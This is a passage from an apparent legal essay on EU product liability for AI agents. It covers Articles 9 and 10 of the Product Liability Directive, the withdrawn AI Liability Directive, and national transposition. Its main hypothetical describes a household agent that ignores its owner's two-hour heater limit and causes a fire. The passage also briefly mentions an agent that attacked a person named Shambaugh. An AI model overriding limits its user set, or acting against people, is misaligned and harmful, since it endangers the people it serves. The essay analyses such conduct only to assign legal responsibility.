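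The old rules made victims bear the first €500 of any property damage. The new rules remove that deduction (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so small losses are now more likely to be worth including in a group claim.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This protects hobbyists, but a company that builds their code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. Software given away for free is not exempt if a company supplies it as part of its business.

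In the purchasing-agent case, nobody has a claim under the directive. The supplier is a company, and its catalogue is business data. The 3,000 customers lost time and postage, but these losses did not result from injury or from damage to their own property or data. The volunteers who wrote the scaffold would be exempt anyway.

### Disclosure and the presumptions in Article 10

Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. Unlike the withdrawn proposal, it isn't limited to high-risk systems. A court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which could help when the evidence is thousands of pages of logs. Defendants can ask for the claimant's evidence too.

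In other ways Article 9 is narrower. It applies only to the two sides in an existing lawsuit, so it can't be used to discover whom to sue. It doesn't let courts order a company to preserve evidence, and it covers only evidence the defendant has.

Under Article 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court presumes a defect or a causal link in the following situations.

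| What the claimant must establish | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence, as Article 9 requires: Article 10(2)(a) | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage: Article 10(2)(b) | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances: Article 10(2)(c) | The product was defective |
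| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect: Article 10(3) | The defect caused the damage |
| Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and the defect or causal link is likely: Article 10(4) | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The defendant can rebut every one of these presumptions.

The rule about malfunctions resembles the doctrine Ramakrishnan proposes for American courts, but Ramakrishnan would infer carelessness, whereas the directive presumes a defect. Article 10(4) comes closest to what people usually mean by a presumption for "black box" AI. How much it helps a claimant depends on the country's standard of proof. Where courts normally need to be about 90 per cent sure, a claimant with a 60 per cent chance of being right would lose without the presumption but could win with it. Where courts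 already decide for whichever side is more likely to be right, the presumption may add almost nothing, because the claimant must still show that causation is "likely".

### A fire in Hamburg

Suppose a teacher in Hamburg buys a new household agent in January 2027. She asks it to cut her electricity bill, and it runs an electric heater all night, when power is cheap, despite her two-hour limit. A fire burns her arm and destroys her kitchen and a laptop containing family photographs and her lesson plans.

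She can claim for her arm, the kitchen and the photographs, but not for the lesson plans. She can also claim for the laptop, because she did not use it exclusively for work. If the agent's maker is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or EU representative.

She asks for the agent's log and the results of the maker's safety tests. If the maker has them and refuses to disclose them, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It can also presume a defect if she shows that running the heater past its limit was an obvious malfunction and that this caused the fire. Once the court accepts the defect, it will presume that the defect caused the fire if fires are typical of agents that ignore heater limits.

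The maker might blame faulty wiring in the heater. A log showing that the agent switched the heater off three hours before the fire could rebut the presumption. If the log is unclear and an expert thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent was responsible, she may be able to rely on Article 10(4). That could decide the case, because German judges normally have to be firmly convinced of a fact. If the wiring and the agent both contributed, the maker still owes her the full amount, because a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability, although her own carelessness could.

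The maker also owes nothing if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the agent was under the maker's control. AI developers may use this defence often, since models keep behaving in ways their developers didn't expect. But the defence fails if the developer could have found the defect with existing tests, even if it didn't run them.

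The AI Liability Directive would have added little to this claim. The teacher would have had to prove that the maker was at fault, and a household agent would probably not have been high-risk, so she could not have used Article 3 to get the test results. The directive would have been more useful if a landlord had caused the fire by running the agent carelessly, since a landlord who only uses a product is not its manufacturer.

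### Progress on national laws

By late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the laws required by the Product Liability Directive, and another twelve countries had drafts. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. A Swedish parliamentary committee has backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026), more than three weeks after the directive's deadline.

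The delays matter because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a country passes a law to implement it. If the fire happened in a country that had missed the deadline, the judge would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but could not apply Article 10 directly against the maker. The victim might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

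The national laws also differ, even though the directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient. Finland has used one of the permitted exceptions to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have also worded the "excessive difficulties" condition less strictly. Reed Smith notes that the directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether the wording complies with the directive.

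### Paying for accidents that care would not have prevented

A presumption of causality will make some defendants pay for harm they did not cause, but refusing to presume causation also produces mistakes. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent started the fire, a court that presumes causation will be wrong in four such cases out of ten, while one that rejects the claim will be wrong in six.

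The objection is stronger against Article 10(3), which doesn't require the claimant to show that causation is likely. Damage can be typical of a defect and still usually have another cause. Suppose an agent sometimes ignores a heater's time limit, but nine in ten heater fires come from bad wiring. Once the teacher proves the defect, the maker must pay unless it produces evidence about the wiring, and the fire may have destroyed that evidence.

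This objection was even stronger against the AI Liability Directive. A fault can be "reasonably likely" to have influenced an output even if the harm would probably have happened without it. If the fault caused the harm in only 30 out of 100 cases, and the court presumed causation in all 100, the defendant would pay for 70 accidents that it could not have prevented by taking care.

Yet having to pay for those accidents can make a defendant with few assets take care. Like the rule in *Zuchowicz*, a presumption could lead the developer with $5 billion to adopt the advanced regime, but not the comprehensive one.

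A presumption would also make it worthwhile for the two owners to read the agent's orders, unless they could use a log to prove which accidents would have happened even if they had read them. A presumption can encourage people to keep records or to take care, but it does not always do both.

### Defensive design and vague wording

Companies might respond to the presumptions by protecting themselves from lawsuits instead of preventing harm. Reed Smith already advises them to review which documents they keep and to protect confidential legal analysis, because in many EU countries a company can't keep its in-house lawyers' advice out of court. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company could take it as a reason to write less down or run fewer tests, since courts can't use Article 9 to make it disclose a test it never ran.

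The Product Liability Directive removes some of the incentives for manufacturers to act defensively. A manufacturer can't escape liability to a victim through its terms of service, or reduce it by showing that someone else misused the product. Releasing a safer version also doesn't make the old one defective, so companies need not fear that an improvement will be treated as an admission of a defect.

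Other provisions could have the opposite effect. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its software updates, or by a lack of necessary safety updates, while it controls the software. A developer that hosts its model clearly has that control, but one that publishes the weights may be able to argue that it has given up control. This would give developers another reason to publish, in addition to those that already come from missing records.

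Another fair criticism is that nobody knows exactly what "excessive difficulties", "likely" or "typically consistent" will mean. This uncertainty weakens deterrence, because a developer with few assets will take the extra care only if it is fairly sure that the court would presume causation. Courts can clarify these phrases over time, and the directive requires countries to publish their higher courts' final judgments. But developers are making decisions about AI agents now, before there are any judgments to read.

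### What courts could already do

Another objection is that the presumptions are unnecessary because European courts can already infer causation. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Frenchman who developed multiple sclerosis soon after being vaccinated against hepatitis B. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The court held that national judges could still infer a defect in the vaccine and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing of the illness and the absence of a family history. However, they could not treat a fixed set of facts as automatic proof.

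This shows that victims had some help before the new directive, which weakens the claim that withdrawing the AI Liability Directive left them with none. But a rule that allows a court to infer causation helps a victim less than one that requires the court to presume it. Article 10(4) creates such a requirement for individuals with product liability claims, while the supplier still depends on a national judge being willing to draw the inference.

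The European Commission expected national courts to adapt their rules case by case. It objected that businesses would then struggle to predict their liability and insure against it, especially if they operated in several countries. This is a good reason for a common rule, but a weaker one if the rule depends on phrases that each country's courts may interpret differently.

### Defendants who can't pay or can't be found

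A presumption of causality can help a claimant win a case, but the defendant may still be unable to pay. If the maker of the household agent went bankrupt, the presumption would strengthen the teacher's claim to a share of its remaining assets. She might recover more by suing the developer of the underlying model. The Product Liability Directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective, and the teacher could claim the full amount from either company. But she would need to show that the model was defective, and the developer might also be unable to pay.

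The directive also gives some help to victims who can't identify a product's maker. If they can't find a responsible company in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable itself, and the same rule applies to some online marketplaces. This helps when somebody sold the product, but not in a case like that of Shambaugh, who knew which agent had attacked him but not who was running it, and whose complaint was about the operator's conduct.

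The AI Liability Directive's disclosure orders might have helped some victims identify a deployer, because victims could have asked a developer for evidence before suing. But they would have had to know which system was involved, and the orders would have covered only high-risk systems. If the operator had downloaded the model, the developer might have had no record to disclose.

Article 8(5) of the Product Liability Directive allows countries to use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones for victims who get nothing because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or because nobody is liable under the directive. These schemes should preferably not use public money, and no country is required to have one. The AI Liability Directive would have required the Commission, five years after countries had to apply it, to consider compulsory insurance and strict liability for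 operators, but its withdrawal ended that plan too. A national scheme could pay the teacher if the maker went bankrupt. But if it charged every AI company the same levy, it would give none of them a reason to build a safer agent.
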